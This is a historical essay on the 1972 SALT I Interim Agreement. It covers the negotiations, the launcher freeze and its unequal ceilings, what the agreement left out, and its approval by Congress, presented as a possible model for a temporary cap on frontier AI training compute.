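# The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement as a model for a temporary freeze on frontier AI training

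## Why did Washington and Moscow agree on a freeze before a full treaty?

On 26 May 1972, US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969–72, or SALT I. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the two countries' launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years, with some replacement allowed. It was designed as a stopgap, and the State Department letter submitting it for approval described limits "pending the negotiation of a treaty covering more complete limitations". No such treaty had been signed when the five years ran out in October 1977.

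The Interim Agreement interests people who design AI agreements because they face a similar problem. Washington and Moscow distrusted each other and could not agree on a fair final balance, while the Soviet Union was building missiles fast. They froze missile launchers, which they could count, and left much of the rest of the competition for later.

A comparable agreement on AI would apply to frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models of their day. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute cap limits how many FLOP any one run may use.

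The Interim Agreement counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) at sea. A missile's throw-weight is the useful load it can carry, which limits how many warheads it can deliver. By 1970 engineers could fit a missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. A missile defence, or anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads.

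### The two arsenals around 1970

The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, but the Soviet Union kept building. During the SALT I years, Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500, at some 200 a year, and Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled, according to a State Department history reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. At that pace, the Soviet Union added ICBMs equal to nearly a fifth of the American ICBM force each year the talks continued.

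Launchers were only one measure, though. The United States led in long-range bombers, and its MIRV programme gave it a growing lead in warheads. Washington worried about the size of some Soviet missiles, above all a heavy ICBM it called the SS-9. Missiles with that much throw-weight might one day carry enough warheads to destroy American ICBMs in their silos.

The two sides' missile defences were lopsided in another way. The Soviet Union had a limited ABM system around Moscow. The American programme, Safeguard, was more ambitious, with up to 12 sites planned, the first of them to guard ICBM fields. But most of Safeguard had not yet been built, and Congress was reluctant to pay for it.

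### The freeze Moscow refused

In January 1964, eight years before the Interim Agreement, President Lyndon Johnson proposed in *Radio and Television Remarks on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964) that both sides explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles. His proposal was much wider than the 1972 freeze, since it covered planes as well as missiles and defensive weapons as well as offensive ones. The two sides never agreed to it. That July, a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

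NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* explains that the United States was well ahead in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there. A freeze preserves the ranking that exists when it starts, so a side that is behind and still building has little reason to sign.

NTI also reports that in 1966 and 1967 the United States wanted to negotiate only on missile defences, while the Soviet Union wanted the same talks to cover offensive weapons. By 1970 they had swapped positions. The most likely explanation is that their arsenals had changed, and each government wanted to discuss offensive weapons when the other side's missiles were the bigger problem.

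The talks took several more years to begin. Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that the two countries would open talks, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, which began on 20 August, postponed them indefinitely. Moscow renewed the offer on 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, with Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, leading the American delegation.

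### Two deadlocks

The delegations first deadlocked over which weapons counted as strategic, according to Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007), a longer copy of the State Department history. The Soviet side wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This included American bombers on aircraft carriers and at European bases, known as forward-based systems, but excluded Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach America. The United States wanted to count only intercontinental weapons. Its forward-based forces were there to protect allies, and bargaining them away in a two-party negotiation would have compromised its commitments to those allies.

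After attempts at a comprehensive agreement failed, the two sides disagreed about whether to settle missile defences first. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed doing so and leaving offensive limits for later.

There was a reasonable argument for limiting defences before offensive weapons. Suppose one country builds a defence that can stop a hundred warheads. Its rival can restore the old threat by adding a hundred more, and MIRVs let it put them on existing missiles. The first country then has a reason to enlarge its defence. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes this spiral as the reason ABM systems looked destabilising. If this is right, a strict limit on defences removes one motive for building more offensive weapons and should make offensive limits easier to agree on later. Some American officials thought so and were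 willing to accept the Soviet offer.

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were not willing to limit defensive forces alone. *SALT Issues for the Future*, a passage from one of Nixon's foreign policy reports, warned that doing so would endanger the strategic balance. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by the historians Garrity and Mahan, uses the White House tapes to reconstruct a second concern, about bargaining. Moscow most wanted to stop Safeguard, the American missile defence system. If Washington gave it up in a separate treaty, it would have little left to trade for a halt to the Soviet missile programme, which would meanwhile continue.

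### The bargain of 20 May 1971

Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke the deadlock through a private channel. Smith and the secretaries of state and defence did not know about it. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* describes the scope of the State Department's documentary volume on SALT I, which prints extracts from the two men's exchanges. Readers can therefore follow the deal almost draft by draft.

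Kissinger made the opening offer on 9 January 1971. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, he told Dobrynin that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if both sides kept working on offensive limits and neither started new land-based missiles until they had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. When Dobrynin asked about submarines, Kissinger said he had no specific proposal and left the matter to later negotiation.

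In February Dobrynin reported that the Politburo agreed in principle. The drafts that followed were much further apart than that suggests. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, summarised them for Nixon in March:

- The American draft of February had dates in it. Construction of new ICBM launchers would stop on 1 April 1971, and neither side would complete any after 1 January 1972. Modernisation could go on. The formal agreement would run for an initial five years.
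- The Soviet reply of 12 March proposed a separate ABM agreement that year. Only afterwards would Moscow be ready "in principle" to "discuss the question" of an offensive freeze, and the draft gave no date for one.
- A joint text of 16 March dropped the American dates but kept the freeze, at the level of a day still to be agreed. It also allowed replacement only by weapons of the same category, so that the Soviet Union could not swap old ICBMs for SS-9s.

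Even then, Moscow had not accepted the timing. In a note that spring, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, the Soviets called a freeze acceptable in principle but wanted to leave the details until after an ABM agreement. Kissinger wrote in the margin that the two sides would conclude both discussions simultaneously. Much of the remaining argument was about this timing. If the ABM treaty came first, the United States would lose its leverage, and the Soviets could keep building silos while diplomats discussed the freeze.

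Running two negotiations at once also caused trouble. In early May the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, described to Smith in Vienna terms very close to those Kissinger had offered Dobrynin. Smith took them for a new Soviet proposal. In the telephone transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger complains to Dobrynin that the American delegation now wants to answer an offer that was really the president's own, and that he cannot tell them so. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make the offer. When they turned to the text of the leaders' letter, Kissinger asked for stronger wording on simultaneity. Dobrynin said that going back to Moscow would take another two weeks, and Kissinger settled for an understanding on the record outside the letter.

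In a short public statement on 20 May 1971, Nixon announced that the two governments would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit ABMs, and that together with it they would agree on "certain measures with respect to the limitation of offensive strategic weapons" (*Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, 1971). The statement did not specify the measures or the weapons.

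Smith learned of this over breakfast on 19 May, and his record of the conversation is another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian. He objected that the draft in effect had the two countries agreeing to agree. He then asked whether the halt would affect Minuteman III, the American missile that carried MIRVs, and Kissinger said it would not. Smith pointed out that the halt would therefore limit Soviet offensive programmes and leave American ones alone, and implied that it would be "quite a trick if we could pull it off".

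### What each side gained by not waiting

Smith's remark largely explains the American preference. The United States had no plans to build more launchers in the next few years, so a freeze on launchers would barely constrain it. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of signing, recommended defending the deal on the grounds that it affected no current American offensive programme, that Soviet production was running at full rate, and that the United States could not race in missile numbers until 1978. The same notes warned that the offensive agreement ratified Soviet superiority in numbers, and that Moscow could catch up in MIRVs while Washington could not catch up in missiles. That objection was strong, but it did not show that waiting would be better, because a year's delay would probably have widened the gap.

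Nixon was also under pressure from Congress. The Senate had approved money for his ABM programme, Safeguard, by a single vote in August 1969, and the Vietnam War had turned many legislators against new weapons of any kind. Safeguard might lose its value as a bargaining chip before Nixon could use it. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that by late 1970 Nixon had little to show on Vietnam or China and needed a breakthrough on at least one issue. In Cameron's account, Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the final terms, but no better deal was available.

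Washington at first wanted one comprehensive agreement, and *SALT Issues for the Future* still promised an initial accord "as broad and comprehensive as possible". It acknowledged that even a modest accord would give both sides a stake in building on it, but that a token one might do harm. The Interim Agreement lies somewhere between modest and token, and people argued for years about which it was closer to.

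There is less evidence on Soviet motives, and much of it consists of American guesses. Moscow plainly wanted to stop Safeguard, preferably without accepting a freeze in return. It kept trying to do so after 20 May, when the Soviet delegation to the resumed Vienna talks again wanted to finish the ABM agreement before turning to the freeze. But the freeze it accepted was only modestly restrictive. It could complete the silos it had already begun, modernise its missiles and develop its own MIRVs. In return it got a permanent limit on American defences and American acceptance of at least rough equality. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that the Soviet leaders wanted to turn their growing power into diplomatic standing. Nixon thought that economic difficulties and the quarrel with China were also pushing Moscow's civilian leaders towards a deal.

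A partial agreement also suited both governments because it settled very little. It left out bombers, MIRVs and the forward-based systems that had blocked the first year of talks. *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the official text with a commentary, calls it a "holding action", and the agreement's terms stated that nothing in it would prejudice the scope of a later treaty. Each side could therefore accept numerical limits for five years that it would never have accepted permanently.

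Accounts differ on how much credit the private channel deserves. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, lists the agreed approach to SALT among its achievements, and he told Smith that only such secrecy could have produced the result. The channel did produce a decision from both leaderships after more than a year of deadlock. Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) reads the same documents as showing a president with an uncertain grasp of the issues and an adviser who kept better-informed officials away from him. Submarines are a fair example of the channel's drawbacks. Kissinger went into the January meeting without a position on them, and the May announcement did not mention them, so the delegations still had to work out whether and how to limit a fast-growing part of the Soviet force.

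Settling that and the other details took another year, a secret trip by Kissinger to Moscow in April 1972 and the summit itself. Offence and defence remained linked, but unevenly, because the limits on defence were permanent and the limits on offence were not. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird apparently noticed the problem as early as May 1971, because the leaders had written of a "treaty" on ABMs but only an "agreement" on offensive forces. The American delegation tried to fix it with a formal statement on 9 May 1972. The delegation said that if the two countries had no fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years, US supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that would be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty.

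## What did the agreement freeze, and what did it allow?

The Interim Agreement's eight articles and Protocol take up only a few pages in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) copy, *Interim Agreement* (1972). Most of the restrictions concern what the two countries could build after signing, and only the submarine provisions set numerical ceilings.

### Land-based missiles

Article I barred both countries from starting work on additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The ban covered open launch pads as well as silos. Each side could finish launchers under active construction on the day of signing, but the State Department told Nixon that neither could restart work it had suspended. Because moving a silo means digging another one, the rule also stopped both sides from relocating launchers.

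Article II was aimed at the Soviet SS-9. It prohibited both countries from converting launchers for light missiles, or for types that dated from before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy missiles. In 1972 the SS-9 was the only modern heavy ICBM on either side. The American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13 were light, while the American Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8 were older types. Because the Soviet Union could neither build new silos nor convert existing ones, it was limited to the SS-9 launchers it already had or was building. American estimates put these at 313 (Barnaby, Haagerup and colleagues, *European Security, SALT and U.S.-European Relations*, 1972). The United States had no modern heavy missiles and, under the same rules, could not build silos for any. The two governments never agreed on a definition of "heavy", which caused trouble later.

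Article IV gave both sides broad freedom to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers within the other limits. The State Department confirmed that the United States could convert its silos for Minuteman III and its submarine tubes for the new Poseidon missile, both of which carried MIRVs. Barnaby and colleagues found only one restraint on quality, a limit on the size of ICBMs that followed from the two sides' agreement not to enlarge their silos significantly.

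The other articles set out how the agreement would run:

- Article V left each side to check compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. Neither could interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal what it was doing.
- Article VI sent questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty created.
- Article VII committed both sides to keep negotiating on offensive weapons.
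- Article VIII brought the agreement into force together with the ABM Treaty, for five years or until a fuller agreement replaced it. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to state what the events were. The article contains no procedure for extending the five years.

### Where the missile totals come from

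The SALT I Interim Agreement sets no total for ICBMs. Accounts of SALT I often give ceilings of 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but neither figure appears in the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, for example, describes the two countries as limited to those numbers of silos.

Both numbers came from the United States. In its letter of 10 June 1972, the State Department reported that the United States had 1,054 operational launchers and none under construction. It estimated the Soviet total, including launchers under active construction, at "about 1,618". As Barnaby and colleagues pointed out that summer, the Soviet Union had not supplied its own figure.

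Because the agreement gave no total, the negotiators did not have to agree on how many silos the Soviet Union had. A satellite photograph of a new silo being dug would suggest a breach whatever the starting number was. But the real Soviet ceiling depended on which silos were under active construction on 26 May, and only the Soviet side knew that for certain.

For submarines, the negotiators did specify numbers, so they had to argue about the starting point. Barnaby and colleagues report that the Soviet side claimed 48 submarines with 768 launchers and that the American estimate was lower. The two sides settled on a baseline of 740 launchers, counting those in service and under construction.

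This baseline mattered because the Soviet Union could build up to it without giving anything up. *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, an American document for defending the deal, held in the National Security Archive, puts the Soviet submarine force at about the same size as the American one, which had 656 launchers. If that was right, the baseline let the Soviet Union add about 80 launchers this way. The true number may have been smaller, since the notes may not have counted some older Soviet submarines.

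### Trading old launchers for new ones

The United States could exceed its baseline of 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union its baseline of 740, only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, either ICBM launchers of pre-1964 types or launchers on older submarines. Even with these exchanges, the Protocol limited the United States to 710 submarine launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62.

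The United States had 54 Titans that it could retire, which is where the figure of 710 comes from (656 + 54). The Soviet Union needed to retire 210 launchers to reach 950 (740 + 210). If both countries took those launchers from their land-based forces and used the option in full, the numbers would change as follows:

| | US at signing | US after full replacement | USSR at signing | USSR after full replacement |
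| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,000 | 1,618 | 1,408 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 710 | 740 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,358 |

The rule let each country shift part of its force from land to sea, but not increase the total. Barnaby and colleagues expected the Soviet Union to use this option and the United States not to. The American option was small in any case. The 41 American submarines carried 16 missiles each, so three more submarines would have added 48 launchers, six fewer than the Protocol allowed.

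A country had to begin dismantling the old launchers by the time the replacement submarine started sea trials, and finish within the shortest period the two sides could agree on. For the Soviet Union, dismantling had to start by the time the submarine carrying its 741st launcher began sea trials.

American officials presented the exchange as a concession by Moscow, but it is hard to see it as much of one, because Moscow was giving up some of its oldest weapons for some of its newest. The briefing notes describe the older Soviet ICBMs as large and "soft", meaning poorly protected against attack. Such missiles are most useful to a country that fires first, because they would probably not survive an attack. Replacing them with missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, should therefore have made a first strike a little less tempting.

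The Soviet Union could keep its diesel-powered submarines with short-range missiles in addition to the 950 launchers it was allowed, but any of their launchers that it fitted with modern missiles would count toward the limit. The Protocol allows a country to trade in launchers on "older submarines" generally, but the State Department read this as excluding the old missiles on diesel boats. On that reading, Moscow could not exchange those launchers for new ones.

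### Why the ceilings were unequal

Under the agreement, the Soviet Union had 648 more launchers than the United States, or nearly 40 per cent more. Senator Henry Jackson, the agreement's most prominent critic in Congress, immediately objected that it froze the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in missile payload and let the Soviet Union build a far larger submarine fleet.

Officials defended the agreement mainly by comparing it with having none. The briefing notes estimated that the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, with more than 1,000 launchers. Kissinger, replying from Moscow to Jackson's statement, wrote in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the agreement held the Soviet submarine force about 25 boats below what it could have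 reached. On payload, he made the familiar point that the agreement stopped no American programme.

They also argued that launchers were a poor measure of strength. According to the briefing notes, Minuteman III would increase the number of warheads on American land-based missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without new silos. The United States had about 450 B-52 bombers. The Soviet Union had about 190 heavy bombers according to the notes, or 140 according to Barnaby and colleagues' paper. American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones and could spend more of their time within range of their targets.

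The five-year limit was also part of the defence of the agreement. In *Press Conference by Henry Kissinger*, from June 1973, Kissinger (1973) rejected the charge that he had accepted "numerical inferiority", because the United States could not have closed the gap in five years anyway. He said the same numbers would have a different meaning in a permanent agreement, where the overall forces should be substantially equal.

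The Soviet Union argued that it needed a larger submarine force because its submarines had to travel much further to reach their patrol areas, while American ones could use bases in Scotland and Spain. Barnaby and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union might need three submarines for every two American ones to keep an equal number on station. That is close to the ratio between the Soviet ceiling of 62 and the 41 submarines the United States actually had. The American delegation rejected the Soviet argument, but the numbers it accepted are consistent with it.

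William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, made a detailed case against the ceilings in his Senate testimony of July 1972 (Van Cleave, 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*). He attacked the comparison between the ceilings and what the Soviets would build without an agreement. Officials were now projecting 1,000 more Soviet ICBMs and a fleet of over 90 modern submarines within five years, although they had repeatedly predicted that Soviet construction would soon level off. The projection also assumed that the United States would do nothing in response, yet Nixon had suggested that without an agreement he would spend an extra $15 billion a year.

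Van Cleave had a point about the forecast of a thousand ICBMs in five years, which simply extended the recent pace of 200 a year. Even according to the briefing notes, the Soviets had perhaps not intended to go above their present numbers. If so, the agreement prevented less than its defenders claimed. It was still worth something, because Moscow could have changed its plans at any time and was now formally obliged not to build more.

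Van Cleave preferred to compare the agreement with the balance in November 1969, when the talks opened and the two countries had about the same number of ICBMs. A freeze then would have kept the United States slightly ahead. The comparison is a fair measure of how much the American position had slipped, but it is less useful for judging the choice in 1972 because, by Van Cleave's own account, the Soviet Union had shown no interest in equal ceilings at the earlier levels.

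He also objected that by approving the unequal numbers, Congress would endorse them in front of the world. Other governments might then treat the United States as the weaker power, even if the military balance was better than the launcher count suggested. Kissinger did not really answer this by pointing to warheads and bombers, since the launcher numbers were the ones everyone could read in the agreement.

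### What the two sides left out

The limits applied only to launchers for long-range, land-based missiles in fixed positions and for ballistic missiles on submarines. Several important forces were therefore outside them:

- Heavy bombers. The briefing notes blame this largely on the early deadlock over forward-based systems.
- American forward-based aircraft, and the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. Kissinger said in 1973 that the United States had "managed to avoid having to address" the Soviet view on forward-based systems in SALT I.
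- Cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power like small pilotless aircraft. Every limit in the agreement refers to ballistic missiles.
- Mobile ICBMs, which a country can move around by road or rail. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, an official American account of the talks, the Soviet side argued that a freeze should not apply to weapons that neither country had. The United States wanted a ban because satellites would have difficulty keeping count of them.
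- British and French missile submarines. Neither country took part in the talks, though both were American allies in NATO.

The agreement also placed no limit on the number of warheads a missile could carry. Launchers for testing and training had a looser rule, which barred each side from significantly increasing their number.

### Articles, agreed statements and one-sided statements

Much of the agreement's detail is in accompanying statements. These did not all have the same standing, so a reader has to know which kind of statement a sentence comes from before relying on it.

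Nixon and Brezhnev signed the articles and the Protocol, which is an integral part of the agreement. Beneath these are three grades of statement:

- Agreed statements, which Smith and Semenov, the heads of the two delegations, initialled on 26 May 1972. The permission to finish silos already under construction is in one of these, as is the rule against significantly larger silos.
- Common understandings, in which one delegation made a statement and the other confirmed that it shared the view. Smith, for instance, stated that a "significant" increase in silo dimensions meant more than 10–15 per cent, and Semenov replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. The two delegations used the same method to promise that they would observe the limits from the day of signing.
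- Unilateral statements, in which one delegation put its own position on record without the other's agreement.

The text the White House released in 1972, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement*, groups the initialled statements and the common understandings together as "agreed interpretations", all of which both governments had accepted. It lists the unilateral statements separately.

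Either side could reject the other's unilateral statements, as the United States did with the Soviet claim about NATO submarines. On 17 May 1972 Semenov stated that the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies combined, and that it would have the right to a matching increase if the allies added submarines beyond those they already had or were building. On 24 May Smith replied that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Semenov repeated the claim on the day of signing, and Smith again rejected it.

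The published record therefore contains the Soviet claim, but the agreement does not include the right that Moscow asserted. This is easy to miss in FAS's copy, where the claim directly follows a series of American statements. The version in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement* (1972) has a heading that identifies the claim as a unilateral Soviet statement.

The dispute was unlikely to matter before 1977. Barnaby and colleagues expected Britain and France to have no more than eight such submarines between them before then. With the 41 American ones, that made 49, one below the Soviet figure.

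The United States also relied on unilateral statements. On 20 May it withdrew its proposal for an explicit ban on mobile ICBMs and declared instead that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. On 26 May it gave its own definition of a heavy missile, after failing to get a common one. The Soviet Union had accepted neither statement, so if it ignored them, the United States could protest but could not cite a term both sides had agreed to.

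## How did it take effect without Senate consent to a treaty?

After the signing in Moscow, both governments still had to approve the two agreements before they could take effect. In the State Department letter of 10 June 1972, Secretary of State William Rogers recommended that Nixon send the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress. Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Rogers proposed a joint resolution for the Interim Agreement, which, like any other law, needs a simple majority in each house and the president's signature.

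Rogers's reason for not using the treaty process was that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would apply only until the two countries had negotiated a fuller treaty. Presidents conclude many agreements with other countries on their own authority, but Congress had to vote on this one because of a law it had passed in 1961.

### The 1961 Act

Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act prohibited any action that would oblige the United States "to disarm or to reduce or to limit the Armed Forces or ...", unless the president used the treaty procedure or Congress authorised the action through "further affirmative legislation".

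The provision is still in force as section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the United States Code. govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* prints the current text and, in the notes, the text that applied in 1972. In 1994 Congress narrowed the provision to limits that bind the country "in a militarily significant manner". Whether a cap on AI training would count as a limit on armaments is an open question.

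A freeze on missile launchers clearly limited US arms, which the Arms Control and Disarmament Act allowed only through a treaty or legislation. The Act's 1972 wording restricted action "under this chapter or any other law", so the White House might have argued that it did not restrict the president's own constitutional powers. Nixon did not make that argument. He called the result an executive agreement, and lawyers call this kind a congressional-executive agreement because the president makes it and both houses approve it.

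The Act does not say when to use a treaty and when to use legislation. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, wrote in a 1988 memorandum that neither the Act nor the Constitution settles the choice. The memorandum appears in a footnote to the Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), a legal opinion written for the White House.

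### Through the House and the Senate

Nixon presented the Moscow agreements to a joint session of Congress on the evening of 1 June, in an address broadcast live on radio and television, according to the Office of the Historian. Two weeks later he spoke to members of five congressional committees. The Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011) quotes him telling them that he was not asking Congress to accept his decision on "blind faith".

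The joint resolution gave the House of Representatives a vote, which it would not have had on a treaty. The two agreements were so closely connected that members also had to study the treaty, on which they could not vote. In the House debate, Representative John Ashbrook quoted the Foreign Affairs Committee's report, which called an understanding of both "essential". The committee recommended the Interim Agreement without reservations. On 18 August the House approved it as House Joint Resolution 1227 by 330 votes to 7, according to *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* in Voteview's database of congressional roll calls.

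The Senate took longer. Its Foreign Relations Committee also approved the agreement without reservations, but Senator Jackson then proposed an amendment about the next round of talks, and the administration supported him. A Baltimore Sun editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) for 11 August, called this odd because officials had spent weeks telling committees that American technology made up for the Soviet lead in launchers, while Jackson said that it could not.

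Senators then failed to agree on how long to debate the amendment. The Republican leader, Hugh Scott, who sponsored it with Jackson, described the deadlock in a transcript held by the Ford Library. On 12 September the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, filed a motion to end the debate, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*. The Senate passed the motion on 14 September by 76 votes to 15.

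The Senate then voted on the Jackson amendment and the agreement on the same day. Sources disagree about the date. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, dates the amendment vote to 11 September. But the Congressional Record (1972) prints the roll call, 56 to 35, in its proceedings for 14 September, and Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* has the same date and count.

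The Senate's final vote was 88 to 2. According to Voteview, the Senate replaced the text of the House resolution with its own, which included the Jackson amendment. The House therefore had to vote again. It accepted the Senate's version on 25 September by 308 votes to 4, as Voteview records, and Nixon signed it on 30 September as Public Law 92-448.

Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, emphasized the support from both parties. He held the ceremony in the White House Treaty Room, where the United States and Spain had ended their war of 1898, and said that this was "not a treaty which ends a war".

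### What the Jackson amendment asked for

The best-known part of the amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American "intercontinental strategic forces" to levels below the Soviet limits. The Interim Agreement had allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers, and Jackson did not want a permanent treaty to do the same.

In another clause, Congress stated that the country's supreme interests could be jeopardised if the two countries reached no fuller agreement within the five-year limit and the survival of American deterrent forces came under threat as a result. Jeopardy to supreme interests was the agreed ground for withdrawal. Smith had told the Soviet delegation much the same on 9 May, but he spoke only for the American delegation.

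The amendment also said the success of the agreements depended on a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernisation. Senator Jacob Javits thought the original wording implied that American forces were not already in good order, and Jackson accepted a small change to remove the implication. He also let Senators Alan Cranston and Robert Taft insert "under present world conditions", to express the hope that such a programme would not always be necessary.

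The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), endorses on its first page a declaration by Nixon and Brezhnev that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" are inconsistent with peaceful relations, but then includes Jackson's call for a vigorous weapons programme. The Senate also added a passage by Cranston and Taft urging the president to seek talks with the Soviet Union, China and other countries on reducing strategic arms.

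Senators argued most about what equality meant. Jackson's own explanations, collected by Arms Control Wonk, varied enough that a treaty could meet one of his definitions and fail another. On 3 August he spoke of having the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers, taking account of throw-weight. By 7 September he had added long-range bombers to the forces to be balanced.

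Opponents of Jackson's text wanted a broader comparison. Senator Edmund Muskie proposed "overall equality" in nuclear strength, which would have let negotiators set American advantages in some weapons against Soviet advantages in others. The Senate did not adopt his wording. It rejected an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington, by 51 votes to 38, after one of Symington's supporters had pointed to American nuclear weapons in 11 foreign countries. Senator William Saxbe complained that Jackson's text committed the United States to equality in intercontinental weapons without regard to its forward-based ones.

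Senator Harold Hughes objected that the amendment undercut an agreement the president had just signed. Two weeks earlier the Senate had approved money for the new Trident missile submarine, and the B-1 bomber was in advanced development. Hughes argued that if improved Soviet weapons were a reason for the United States to leave the agreements, the Soviet Union could make the same argument about these American weapons. His worry was reasonable, although the Interim Agreement permitted modernisation and did not cover bombers.

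Senator Ernest Hollings, on the other hand, thought the amendment too weak. He had voted for the ABM Treaty because its limits were the same for both sides, and he said he would vote against the Interim Agreement because its limits were not. American leads in warheads and bombers did not reassure him, because he correctly saw that nothing in the agreement prevented the Soviet Union from catching up in both.

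### Why a non-binding request mattered

The amendment only "urges and requests", so Nixon could have ignored it without breaking the law. It did not change the Interim Agreement or place any duty on Moscow. It still mattered, mainly because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

Jackson's text asked for a future treaty, which 34 senators could defeat if all 100 voted. In September 1972, 56 senators endorsed his standard for that treaty. Negotiators could see that a treaty with unequal limits might fail, and that Jackson would be the one to say whether it met the standard. As Arms Control Wonk explains, he wrote a text that was hard to vote against and that he could later use to judge the result, as he did with SALT II.

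The White House helped Senator Henry Jackson by accepting the wording of his amendment. According to Senator Charles Percy, the president's press secretary called the amendment consistent with US policy but added that the sponsors' interpretations were their own. The White House probably saw this as an easy way to get the agreement through, but it also made it harder for later officials to dismiss the amendment's standard as one senator's opinion.

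Not all of the 56 senators who voted for the wording were committing themselves to equal numbers of launchers. Percy said he could support it because it was open to interpretation. Saxbe voted for it reluctantly, after the White House assured him that it would not materially affect future negotiations. Some supporters also thought it would help the negotiators. Senator Robert Dole argued that the negotiators could point to Congress when resisting Soviet demands.

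### The 130 days before entry into force

The Interim Agreement took effect on 3 October 1972, 130 days after the two leaders signed it. A gap like this is a risk for any freeze, because it gives each side a reason to do as much as possible of what it will soon have to stop. At the earlier Soviet pace of some 200 ICBMs a year, 130 days would have been enough for about 70 more.

Before the summit, the delegations had settled how both sides would act between signature and entry into force. On 6 May Semenov said that the Soviet side was prepared to proceed on the basis that both countries would "in fact observe" the two agreements from the date of signature. The American delegation replied on 20 May with a more precise version, printed in the FAS copy of the agreement. Until the agreements entered into force, neither side would do anything the agreements would later prohibit. This understanding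 would hold unless one side gave notice that it did not intend to proceed with approval. The Soviet delegation agreed.

This standstill was easier to leave than the agreement itself, which required six months' notice and a statement of reasons. Congress also did not vote on it. The 1961 Act required a treaty or legislation before the United States could take on an obligation to limit its armaments, but the standstill was probably not a legal obligation. Each side merely said how it would behave while the other did the same.

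The standstill had practical consequences. The United States had begun building a missile defence complex near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which the ABM Treaty would not allow it to complete. Rogers mentions the standstill in the part of his letter about this site, so the restriction applied to Malmstrom months before the treaty was in force.

The standstill applied less clearly to new ICBM silos. It covered only what the agreements prohibited, and Article I prohibited new construction only after 1 July 1972. Read literally, this allowed either side to start a silo in the five weeks after the signing. But the agreed statements allowed completion only of launchers already under active construction on 26 May, so the right to finish a silo started after that date would have been doubtful.

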